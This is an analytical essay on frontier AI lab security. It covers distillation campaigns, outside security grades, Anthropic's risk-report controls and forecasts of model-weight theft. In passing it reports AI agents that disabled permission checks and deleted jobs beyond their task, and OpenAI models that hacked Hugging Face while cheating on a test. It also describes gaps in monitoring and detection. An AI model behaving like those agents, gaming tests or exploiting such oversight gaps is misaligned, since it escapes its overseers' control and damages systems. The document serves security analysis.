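OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that they had been victims of distillation. Google described one attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Anthropic blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for campaigns totaling 16 million exchanges, 160 times as many. Those exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account. A busy programmer could have that many in a few weeks, so a lab that examined each account separately might see nothing unusual.

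The US government then took up the accusation, first in the Kratsios memorandum and later, in much more detail, in a joint cybersecurity advisory that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They alleged, for example, that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

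The companies allegedly reached the models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. If one route closed, their software switched to another.

There is good evidence that several of these companies used American models on a large scale, since the labs and the agencies both say so and the labs can see the traffic on their own servers. But the advisory doesn't include the records behind its conclusions, and some of its details are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. Those listed include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek had released the first versions of both its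 models. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates, but then the advisory's dates would be wrong. The models listed for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they came to 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek said it had trained V3. That fraction may understate their value, because a small set of excellent answers can improve a model far more than the same amount of ordinary text. Measuring how much distillation has contributed would require training the same model with and without the copied answers.

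The cost argument has a similar weakness. The agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of obtaining the distilled data. However, DeepSeek had said the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A company with that much hardware could do a great deal of its own research, even if it also copied from others.

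There is good evidence that copying took place, but much less evidence of how much it helped. This matters when judging claims like that of Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who said in September that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". That would follow if distillation were all they did, but a company that distils several models and adds its own research could overtake any one of them.

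The companies have said little, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and the accusations a double standard. The ministry's response is closer to a defence of distillation than a denial that it happened.

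### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary competition

Distillation requires only an account, not a break-in. The lab whose model is distilled keeps everything it had before, although the same is true of stolen weights. The American government still mostly describes distillation as theft, and some reporting goes further. The Washington Examiner wrote that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract models.

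Breach of contract fits the known facts better. The labs' terms forbid customers from using the answers to build competing models, and the agencies accuse the Chinese companies of violating those terms. But getting compensation is harder than proving a breach, because the lab has to show who was behind accounts that an intermediary opened under false details, and then enforce a judgment against a company whose assets are mostly in China.

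A claim for theft of trade secrets would be harder to argue, because the lab would have to show that it had kept the information secret and that the other company obtained it by improper means. American law permits reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it functions) but counts misrepresentation as improper, so the lab could point to the fraudulent accounts. The other company would reply that answers sold to millions of customers are not secret. The lab would have a stronger case over chains of thought that it hides from customers, and the NSA, CISA and FBI list extracting these among the companies' tactics. Copyright is unlikely to help, since American law protects only works with a human author.

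Beijing's argument that this is ordinary competition is partly right. Labs distil their own models all the time, and the agencies themselves call distillation a legitimate technique. The commerce ministry adds that American companies have distilled many Chinese models. But the developers of the models it mentions gave permission by publishing them openly for others to use, while the American labs forbid distillation and try to block it. Still, it is awkward for American labs to insist on permission when they trained their own models on vast amounts of other people's writing, much of it without asking.

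### What labs and governments propose to do

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that labs look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and share what they find with cloud providers and each other. Sharing matters because the companies copying answers spread their requests over many providers, so no provider sees a whole campaign.

Distillers are hard to detect because most heavy users are honest. If a lab had ten million accounts and 24,000 belonged to distillers, a detector that caught 90% of the distillers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 21,600 distillers and nearly 100,000 honest customers. Only 18% of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers. Real figures may be better or worse, but distillers are such a small share of all accounts that even a good detector will produce many false alarms.

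This makes it risky to follow another of the agencies' recommendations, that labs subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers so that the copied data is worth less. In the example, more than four out of five people receiving the degraded answers would be honest customers, who would have no way of knowing that their answers had been altered. The distillers might notice, since the agencies report that distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A lab can reduce the harm by altering answers only where the evidence is very strong, but more distillers will then get unaltered answers.

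Labs could also require new customers to prove who they are, or withhold their best models from the public. Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive, although intermediaries can hire real people to pass the checks. Withholding a model would stop outsiders from distilling it, but the lab would lose most of the revenue that paid for its training.

The government's plans so far consist mainly of help for the labs. In the Kratsios memorandum, the administration promised to share information about foreign campaigns with American companies and help them coordinate their defences, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. It was also exploring ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten China's labs, but Kratsios argued that companies that depend on distillation will struggle as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S.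 accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He may be right in the long run, but those companies will keep whatever they have already copied.

Sanctions would go further. The law that the State Department used against Ding's company covers significant theft of trade secrets, so using it against distillers would raise the question of whether a model's answers can be a trade secret. Congress could avoid that question by passing a law about distillation, but the law would have to distinguish copying a competitor's model from the many ordinary uses of AI-written text in training. China's commerce ministry has promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese companies on these grounds.

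## Grading a lab's protection

Measures against distillation do not protect the weights themselves. Whether a thief could take the weights depends on the lab's security, which outsiders cannot measure directly because labs do not publish enough detail. They have to rely on assessments by people who have studied the lab, the lab's own documents, and the results of attacks on it. For both OpenAI and Anthropic, this evidence indicates that the lab can probably keep out most criminals but cannot reliably keep out a capable state.

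### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. The newspaper got the grade from two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters said it could not independently verify the report.

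Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House on the National Security Council and has examined how both labs protect themselves, made a similar judgement under her own name. She told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well short of what is needed to resist a country like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the labs say about risk and what they spend on security, and said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

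Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair, though an outside reviewer can still show that a lab falls short by finding one serious gap, because a lab's level depends on its weakest protection. But the reviewer may not know about a second control behind the gap that would stop a thief, and may also miss gaps that are visible only from inside. The true level could therefore be higher or lower than the assessed one.

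According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in August that its safeguards did not cover state attackers using new chains of zero-days, and that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. The remaining dispute is whether the two labs fully reach SL3.

That still matters to anyone worried about a crime syndicate or a disloyal engineer. A lab "just below SL3" could have almost every SL3 protection and lack only the one that stops staff from copying the weights, so an insider could still steal the model. Some retellings make the grade even vaguer. Mehta puts the labs "at or below Level 3", which could mean SL1, while ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the same story, puts them at the third level or slightly under it.

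The grade also covers only the weights. Two days before the report, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, which protect bank transfers and state secrets. Such a discovery is more like an algorithmic insight than a set of weights, and a lab that protects its weights at SL3 may protect the discovery much less well.

### What Anthropic says it can stop

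Anthropic describes its security in the risk reports it publishes every few months, and uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-3 covers different attackers from RAND's SL3, though the two are easy to confuse.

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, ASL-3 security is meant to protect weights against most attackers who don't work for a state, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The company puts three groups out of scope:

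- state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance through new methods of attack or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the ability to build new attacks from zero-days
- "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access

SL3 covers insiders, but Anthropic's ASL-3 leaves out those with the best opportunity to steal. A lab could therefore meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3. This evidence supports Rosen's statement better than the anonymous sources do, because it comes from Anthropic itself. The company's actual protection may go further than it promises.

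Anthropic also lists ten controls. Several make a stolen password less useful. Staff log in with a physical key that works only on the genuine site, they must use a device the company has approved, and those with special privileges in the cloud must log in again every hour. The most sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks. Only approved software runs on staff devices, and a second employee has to approve access to the weights. Barriers between parts of the network make it harder for an intruder to move from a weakly guarded system to a well-guarded one. Technical rules prevent anyone from saving the weights to outside cloud storage, a limit on outgoing bandwidth slows large transfers, and software searches the combined logs for unusual activity.

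An outsider can learn from this list what kinds of protection Anthropic has in place, but not how strong they are. For example, Anthropic limits bandwidth but doesn't give the figure. Transferring two terabytes of weights would take under two days at 100 megabits per second, but about six months at 1 megabit per second.

The August report lists the same ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them and did not identify which six, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In February, the only redaction in the list concerned approval by a second employee. The extra redactions could mean Anthropic had found new weaknesses, or that it was being more candid about old ones with readers of the full version. Keeping the details from thieves is sensible, but anyone who reads only the public list will probably think the controls are stronger than they are.

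Anthropic strengthened its security during 2026. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a campaign that began in early April and took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It cut the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but didn't publish the numbers. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which implies that at least some didn't do so before.

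The company said it ran the campaign partly because its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract "well-resourced attackers". ASL-3 does not cover the best-resourced attackers. Even after the campaign, the company claimed no higher level for the weights in its August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) describes the company's weight security as "still stuck at ASL-3".

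Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, includes RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company's plans for itself are in a separate roadmap and are less firm. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as "no hard commitments", although Anthropic also says that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

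One of Anthropic's goals was to start "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. The company reported in April 2026 that it had started them and had replaced that goal with more detailed ones. It plans to complete significant projects of this kind by the time its models can automate AI research. None of this changes the present grade, because starting research doesn't make today's weights safer.

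### The other developers

The news accounts of the December assessments give grades for only two companies. Outsiders must judge the others mainly by their published policies, which state what a company intends to do.

| Developer | Outside grade reported in December 2026 | What the developer's own policy aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At or just below SL3 | Stop most non-state attackers, except insiders with access to systems that process weights |
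| OpenAI | At or just below SL3 | Stronger security controls once a model reaches "High" capability (2025 framework) |
| Google DeepMind | None | SL2 to SL4, depending on how dangerous the model's abilities are (2025 framework) |
| Meta | None | For the most dangerous models, protection as far as is technically and commercially practicable (2025 framework) |
| xAI | None | Stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state (2025 framework) |
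| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba | None | Does not arise for the many models whose weights they publish |

Companies revise these frameworks often, so anyone relying on a 2025 entry should check it against the current version. The entries are also hard to compare. Google DeepMind's framework refers to RAND's levels in recommendations that depend on what a model can do, and its top recommendation applies to models that could automate AI research. Meta's wording would allow the company to stop improving security at whatever point it became too expensive.

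Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer can stop state attackers is weak evidence about the ungraded labs, because Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems and the comparison makes its own shortfall look more normal. It is still reasonable to assume that every lab is below SL4 until one shows otherwise. SL4 requires measures that interfere with ordinary work. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can access, and that it could slow down development. A lab that had done all this would have good reason to advertise it to governments and large customers.

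There is more public information about how the labs guard their buildings and staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes some of their measures, drawing on a *Financial Times* article from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on its board. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff.

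These measures are aimed at a real threat. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. But an outsider can't grade a lab's protection from these measures. A turnstile stops a stranger but not an engineer with a valid badge, and hiring experienced people shows that a lab takes spying seriously but not that it can stop it.

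Successful attacks are better evidence, but still limited. Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, which CBS News reported in September, involved source code. A lab may guard code less closely than weights, so the break-in doesn't show whether OpenAI's weights are at SL3, but it does make it less likely that the company is far above that level.

### Putting a security claim to the test

Five questions bring out most of what a security claim leaves unsaid:

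- Which attackers does the lab say it can stop?
- Which models does the claim cover, and at which sites?
- Does it include insiders, and who counts as one?
- Who checked it, and what were they allowed to see?
- How old is the evidence?

Anthropic's claim that it protects its ASL-3 weights against most non-state attackers is specific enough to try them on.

The claim is fairly clear about attackers. Anthropic lists which groups it aims to stop and which it doesn't, so anyone who reads the whole passage should see that the claim doesn't cover Chinese intelligence. But the word "most" is vague, because the company doesn't say how likely a competent criminal group would be to fail, or how long Anthropic's defences should hold.

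The February report also shows which models the claim covers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 require ASL-3 protection, while the less capable Haiku 4.5 does not. That seems reasonable, since a thief would gain less from Haiku. However, Anthropic first deployed ASL-3 models in May 2025, and by August 2026 the same standard covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release, and a somewhat more capable internal model. Over that period the models became much more attractive to a state, but Anthropic did not add to the list of attackers it promised to stop.

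Sites are harder to pin down, because Anthropic's models also run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. It is very hard to protect a machine from someone with unlimited physical access to it, and Habryka reasoned that an executive at one of the three cloud companies could order such a team to extract the weights from machines in that company's own buildings.

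Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment without exception. His colleague Holden Karnofsky instead pointed out that in May 2025 Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. He thought people at the cloud companies with access to the relevant systems counted as insiders. Habryka called this an extreme stretch of the word. He had understood the exclusion to cover perhaps 50 to 100 people, and thought Karnofsky's reading would make it 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to weights. Habryka answered that under the policy's definition, people with access to the machines count even if they have no authorised access to the weights on them.

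The scenario is unlikely. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth the risk in the following year, and Karnofsky doubted that executives would agree to it at all. But the definition also affects more likely thefts. A crime syndicate could bribe a data centre technician, who has access to machines that process the weights. On Karnofsky's reading, that theft could fall outside the claim, even though Anthropic lists criminal groups among the attackers it protects against. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. The February 2026 report used the same definition of a sophisticated insider.

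Inside the company, the main obstacle for a disloyal engineer is the colleague who has to approve access to the weights. How much this helps depends on how carefully the colleague checks each request. Anthropic's employees do a similar check when they approve many of the commands proposed by AI coding agents. Anthropic found this review weak against even simple attempts to disguise a harmful command, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and people stop paying attention. Requests for access to weights are presumably rarer, so approvers may check them more carefully, but the public report gives no figure for how many they refuse.

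AI agents may also need to count as insiders. According to ai.rud.is, the August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A thief who gained control of such an agent might have been as hard to detect. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all activity on sensitive clusters.

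The claim is weakest on independent checking. Anthropic wrote the risk reports itself. It says it has tried to align its security with general standards such as ISO 27001, but an audit against that standard checks how a company manages information security and would not show whether a skilled gang could steal the weights. In April 2026 the company authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees it, to request an outside review of the risk reports. The trust did not request one for the August report, according to thezvi. RAND assessed the company's security from outside, without access, and Anthropic rejects the result for that reason. The company could settle the matter by giving RAND or another reviewer the access it says RAND lacked.

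Anthropic has allowed this kind of check on a related system. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the software that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. He or she found several weaknesses that the company had not known about, though none as severe as those it already knew of. The results are useful evidence about the monitoring, but they don't show how well the weights are protected.

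The lack of an outside check matters because Anthropic has already had to correct one of its own risk ratings. After it discovered the gap in its contractors' biological filters, it raised its February rating of one biological and chemical weapons risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had assumed in February that a safeguard was working, and nothing suggests that it was dishonest. It could make the same mistake about the security of its weights.

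As for age, the evidence in the August report stops at 15 July 2026, so by early December it was almost five months old. Security can slip in that time even if a lab changes nothing for the worse. ai.rud.is lists three reasons that Anthropic gives for this:

- The company keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies.
- AI models help attackers faster than defenders improve.
- Weights become more tempting as labs close off easier routes, such as distillation.

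Anthropic claims only that, in mid-July 2026, it could stop most criminals and corporate spies from taking the weights of its main models, provided that nobody with access to the machines helped them.

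## Turning the evidence into a probability

A security level describes how well a lab would withstand one attempt by a given type of attacker. The chance of a theft also depends on how many attackers try and how long they have, and nobody has published a count of attempts. Any estimate therefore has to combine the labs' security levels with forecasts and a good deal of judgement.

### What forecasters have predicted

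Most published forecasts come from two websites. Metaculus collects probabilities from its users and reports a median that gives more weight to recent answers. Manifold's users bet play money, and the price of a "yes" serves as the probability.

The broadest question is Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system…*, which covers any theft or leak from a frontier lab before 2030. Metaculus' *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI exceed the indicated amount* excludes minor losses by setting a minimum for the computing used to train the stolen model, with deadlines from 2026 to 2040. No publicly known case would have met the minimum for 2026. An older question, Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), concerned a leak or hack of one particular model, probably Meta's OPT. Meta had begun offering OPT to selected researchers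 a few days before the question opened.

Another Metaculus question concerns a possible theft by AI models themselves. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face on their own while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They used at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Metaculus users have been forecasting whether anyone will confirm that OpenAI weights left the company during the incident.

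Manifold's markets resolve yes only if a theft is followed by a public statement about it. *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models…* requires Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic to disclose a cyberattack and say it believes the attackers stole a proprietary model's weights. Theft by an employee might not count as a cyberattack. *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* requires a credible source to explicitly accuse a sophisticated Russian actor. The stolen model must also have taken more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and its developer must earn over $500 million a year.

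The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, lists an AI-led cyberattack that steals a closed model's complete weights among its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), but it gives no probability for this forecast.

| Event | Deadline | Forecasters and date | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or leak of any frontier lab's weights (Metaculus) | End of 2029 | 6 users, about December 2024 | No usable community figure |
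| Leak or hack of one 175-billion-weight model (Metaculus) | End of 2022 | 57 users, at closing | 1%; resolved No |
| Confirmation that OpenAI weights left in the Hugging Face incident (Metaculus) | End of 2026 | 14 users, September 2026 | 7% |
| Announcement by one of four labs that a cyberattack took weights (Manifold) | End of 2026 | 36 traders, May 2026 | 41% |
| Public accusation of a Russian actor (Manifold) | End of 2029 | 3 traders, December 2025 | 50% |
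| AI-led theft of a closed model's weights (State of AI Report) | The 2027 report | The report's authors, 2026 | Predicted to happen |

Several of these figures mean very little. The 57% and 65% shown on the Metaculus question about theft or leak before 2030 are one visitor's own forecast and that visitor's guess at the crowd's median. Even a reliable community forecast would be weak evidence about theft, because the question also counts leaks, and it covers any model a frontier lab has developed. There have been two such leaks in about four years, LLaMA and Mistral. At that rate, the chance of another by the end of 2029 would be 78%, even if nobody broke into a lab.

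The three traders on the Russian market had staked a total of 107 units of play money, and new markets often start at 50%. The figure is also hard to believe, because a public accusation against Russia can't be more likely than one against anyone, and China has at least as much reason to steal a model.

The 1% on the 2022 question is the closing figure, from when hardly any time remained, so it is weak evidence of foresight. On Metaculus' scoring scale, a steady forecast of 1% would have earned about 99 points, and the community earned 72.6, so its estimate was probably well above 1% for part of the year. About two months after the deadline, LLaMA leaked, which Meta had shared in the same way as the model in the question. The forecasters were right about that model, but the result was not good evidence that Meta's way of sharing models would prevent leaks.

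The 41% for an announced theft is worth examining because the criteria are clear. With seven months left, it was equivalent to about 60% a year, which is very high for something that had never happened. The market was also so thin that one bet of 78 units moved the price from 43% to under 40%. Two automated traders that posted their reasoning put the chance at 18% and 25%. Traders who think such a price is too high have little incentive to correct it, since their stake may be locked up until the deadline. If traders' view of the risk never changed, the price should have fallen to about 6% by early December simply because less time remained.

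The State of AI Report reviewed the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 of them, or 48%, as fully correct. That 48% isn't the probability of an AI-led theft, because the predictions covered topics from chip sales to regulation and some were much more likely to come true than others.

Forecasters also use one another's forecasts. One automated trader on Manifold bet against a theft in 2026 partly because the AI 2027 security forecast has China stealing a model in early 2027. When two forecasts agree, it is worth checking whether one is based on the other.

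### How the AI 2027 forecast is holding up

Dean wrote that forecast in April 2025 to support the AI 2027 scenario. In the scenario, China steals the best model of a fictional leading American lab in early 2027, and the American government finds out within a month. Dean gives a date for the theft but no probability, since a scenario describes a single course of events.

Some of the dated predictions can now be checked. Dean predicted that in December 2026 the American lab would be at level 3 for weights and level 2 for insights, or 3.3 and 2.4 on a finer scale. The reviews that Faisal describes found OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 for weights, so Dean was close but slightly optimistic. Dean also expected China to begin merging its AI companies into a single national project around mid-2026, but in September American agencies were still accusing six separate companies of distillation.

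In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project found that AI had advanced at roughly 65% of the pace predicted in its AI 2027 scenario. If the schedule for theft stretched by the same factor, the date would move from early 2027 to early 2028. But the 65% comes from quantitative measures of AI progress in 2025, and an intelligence service can steal a model whether or not AI is on schedule.

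Dean defines a security level as a 95% chance of defeating a two-month attempt, which is easy to misread as a yearly risk. The yearly risk depends on how often attackers try. If criminal groups made six such attempts in a row on a level 3 lab over a year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 26%. If they made one attempt every two years, the yearly risk would be about 2.5%. The forecast's own numbers don't quite fit the two-month definition. For December 2026, it has an eight-terabyte model leaving at 2.5 terabytes a month, which would take more than three months.

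Dean also drew on polls at two AI security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed. So 78% of the participants thought the chance of theft was above one half, which does not mean they put the chance at 78%. Some may have thought it was only just above one half. A chance of one half over those five years is about 13% a year. People who attend an AI security workshop in Berkeley probably worry about theft more than other security professionals do, so the result may be too high. It is still the most direct published evidence of what specialists think about theft by states.

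The surveys published in 2026 are larger but less direct. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, conducted between April and July. On cybersecurity, 57% expected AI to shift the balance towards attackers, although 81% thought all defensive capabilities were very likely to improve. The published findings give no probability of model theft.

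The same is true of the highlights in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed AI experts and practised forecasters in May and June. The report does forecast cybercrime losses. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. This is some reason to expect more attacks by criminals. However, many of the experts attributed the growth mainly to deception, such as deepfakes and personalised scam messages, which is very different from stealing a lab's weights.

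### From a yearly risk to a deadline

Converting forecasts to a yearly risk and back makes it easier to compare those with different deadlines. If the chance of a theft is p each year, the chance of at least one theft in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 10% yearly risk, the chance of getting through four years without a theft is 0.9^4, or about 66%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 34%. Adding up the yearly risks would give 40%, which is too high because it counts periods with thefts in two or more years more than once.

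A forecast of an announced theft also requires estimates of the share of thefts that labs detect and the share of those that they announce. If both shares are half, a quarter of thefts become public, so the yearly chance of an announced theft is 2.5%, and the chance over four years is about 10%. The chance of any theft over those four years, announced or not, is more than three times as high.

The table changes these starting assumptions one or two at a time.

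| Change to the assumptions | Theft within four years | Announced theft within four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 10% |
| Yearly risk is 5% | 19% | 5% |
| Yearly risk is 20% | 59% | 19% |
| Yearly risk starts at 10% and grows by half each year | 61% | 19% |
| Labs detect only a quarter of thefts | 34% | 5% |
| Labs detect 90% of thefts | 34% | 17% |
| Labs detect 90% and announce 90% of those | 34% | 29% |

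The chance of a theft depends only on the yearly risk and its growth. The chance of an announced theft also depends on the detection rate and the announcement rate, which matter about as much as the yearly risk because the calculation multiplies the three together. A rise in announced thefts could therefore mean that thieves have become more successful, or that labs have become better at detecting thefts and more willing to announce them. A law requiring labs to report thefts would increase the number of announced thefts even if it prevented some thefts.

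Delay further lowers the chance that a theft is announced before the deadline. If labs take 15 months to detect and announce a theft, which is how long the OpenAI forum break-in took to become public, then thefts in the last 15 months of a four-year period would be announced too late to count. In the example, that chance falls from 10% to about 7%.

### What a market on announcements implies about thefts

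The same arithmetic can convert the chance of an announced theft into the chance of any theft. Suppose a well-run prediction market gives a 10% chance of an announced theft within four years. The chance of any theft in that time is about 19% if half of all thefts become public, about 36% if a quarter do, and about 95% if only one in twenty does. Readers who don't know what share of thefts become public can learn very little from such a market about how many thefts there are.

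This gives another reason to doubt Manifold's 41%. If a quarter of thefts become public, the price implied that traders expected about two thefts of proprietary weights from just four labs every seven months. The price would be easier to defend if labs detected and announced almost every theft, but the evidence on detection is discouraging. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) summarised a July 2025 meeting of about 50 experts, who warned that labs were vulnerable to "undetected compromise" because breaches take a long time to discover and labs have limited sight of their own systems. They objected in particular to relying on later discovery or outside tips. Anthropic learned about its contractors in 2026 from such a tip.

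At the second of the workshops Dean used, in January 2025, ten participants gave an average probability of 47% that the American government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. Dean used a higher figure in the scenario because Dean expected the government to be paying close attention by then. Ten people is a very small sample. But if they were right, the government would still be unaware of about half of such thefts after a month, and it might keep quiet about the rest to protect its sources.

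### Several labs and a rising risk

Forecasts often cover "any frontier lab", so the risks of the individual labs have to be combined. If five labs each have an independent 5% yearly risk, the chance that at least one loses its weights is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23% a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that some developers have made no public security commitments, so some labs may be much less secure than others. For the same average risk, this makes little difference to the total. If four labs had a 2% risk and the fifth had 17%, the average would still be 5% and the total about 23%, though a buyer of stolen models would know which lab to start with.

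The assumption that the labs' risks are independent matters much more. The labs rent computers from some of the same cloud companies, install the same open-source packages and buy the same business software. An attacker who found a flaw in one of these could use it against several labs at once. If half of each lab's 5% risk came from flaws that exposed all five labs, the chance of at least one theft would fall from 23% to about 14% a year. If all of the risk came from such flaws, the chance would be 5%, but a theft would mean losing all five labs' models. Treating the labs as independent therefore overstates the chance of any theft in a given year and understates the chance of losing several models at once.

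A theft can also make later ones less likely. After a publicly confirmed theft, every lab would probably tighten its security, as Dean assumes the American lab would in 2027. A secret theft would not have this effect, and the same thief could steal again.

The estimate should also let the yearly risk rise as models gain value. Models that can find unknown software flaws or speed up AI research are worth more to a thief than the chatbots of 2023. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks an unreleased model that greatly accelerated AI research would be among the best targets, because a country that was behind could use it to catch up. As the table shows, a yearly risk that starts at 10% and grows by half each year gives a 61% chance of theft over four years, compared with 34% if it stays at 10%. The growing risk reaches 34% in the fourth year alone.

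Such growth isn't certain, because security improves as well. Anthropic's 2026 campaign presumably reduced the company's risk, at least for a while. The experts at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting expected AI to help defenders find and patch flaws but also to make it easier to deceive staff. If that is right, thieves may increasingly target employees. Insights would then be at greater risk, while the effect on weights would depend on how many employees can still access them.

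### Separate estimates for separate thieves

A single probability of "AI theft" would combine very different events. Each estimate below is the probability that at least one of five labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) suffers that type of theft in the 12 months from December 2026. "Criminals" includes rival companies and staff acting for themselves, in line with RAND's OC3 category. Theft of weights counts only if the thief gets a complete, usable copy of one of the lab's best models.

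| What is lost | Criminals | States |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | About 5% (1% to 10%) | About 15% (5% to 30%) |
| At least one valuable insight | About 80% | Over 90% |
| Answers, copied on a large scale | Practically certain | Unclear whether any state directs it |

The figure for criminals stealing weights assumes one serious attempt every two years on any of the five labs, with a one-in-ten chance of success against a lab at or just below SL3. Criminals might try more often because the weights are extremely valuable, but stolen weights are hard to make money from. Banerjee argues that a thief could not profitably sell access to a stolen model, because the original lab has far more chips and could undercut the price. Another country might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but it would have less reason to if free open-weight models were only a couple of months behind. An activist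 would not need a buyer and might post a model online for ideological reasons, as happened with LLaMA.

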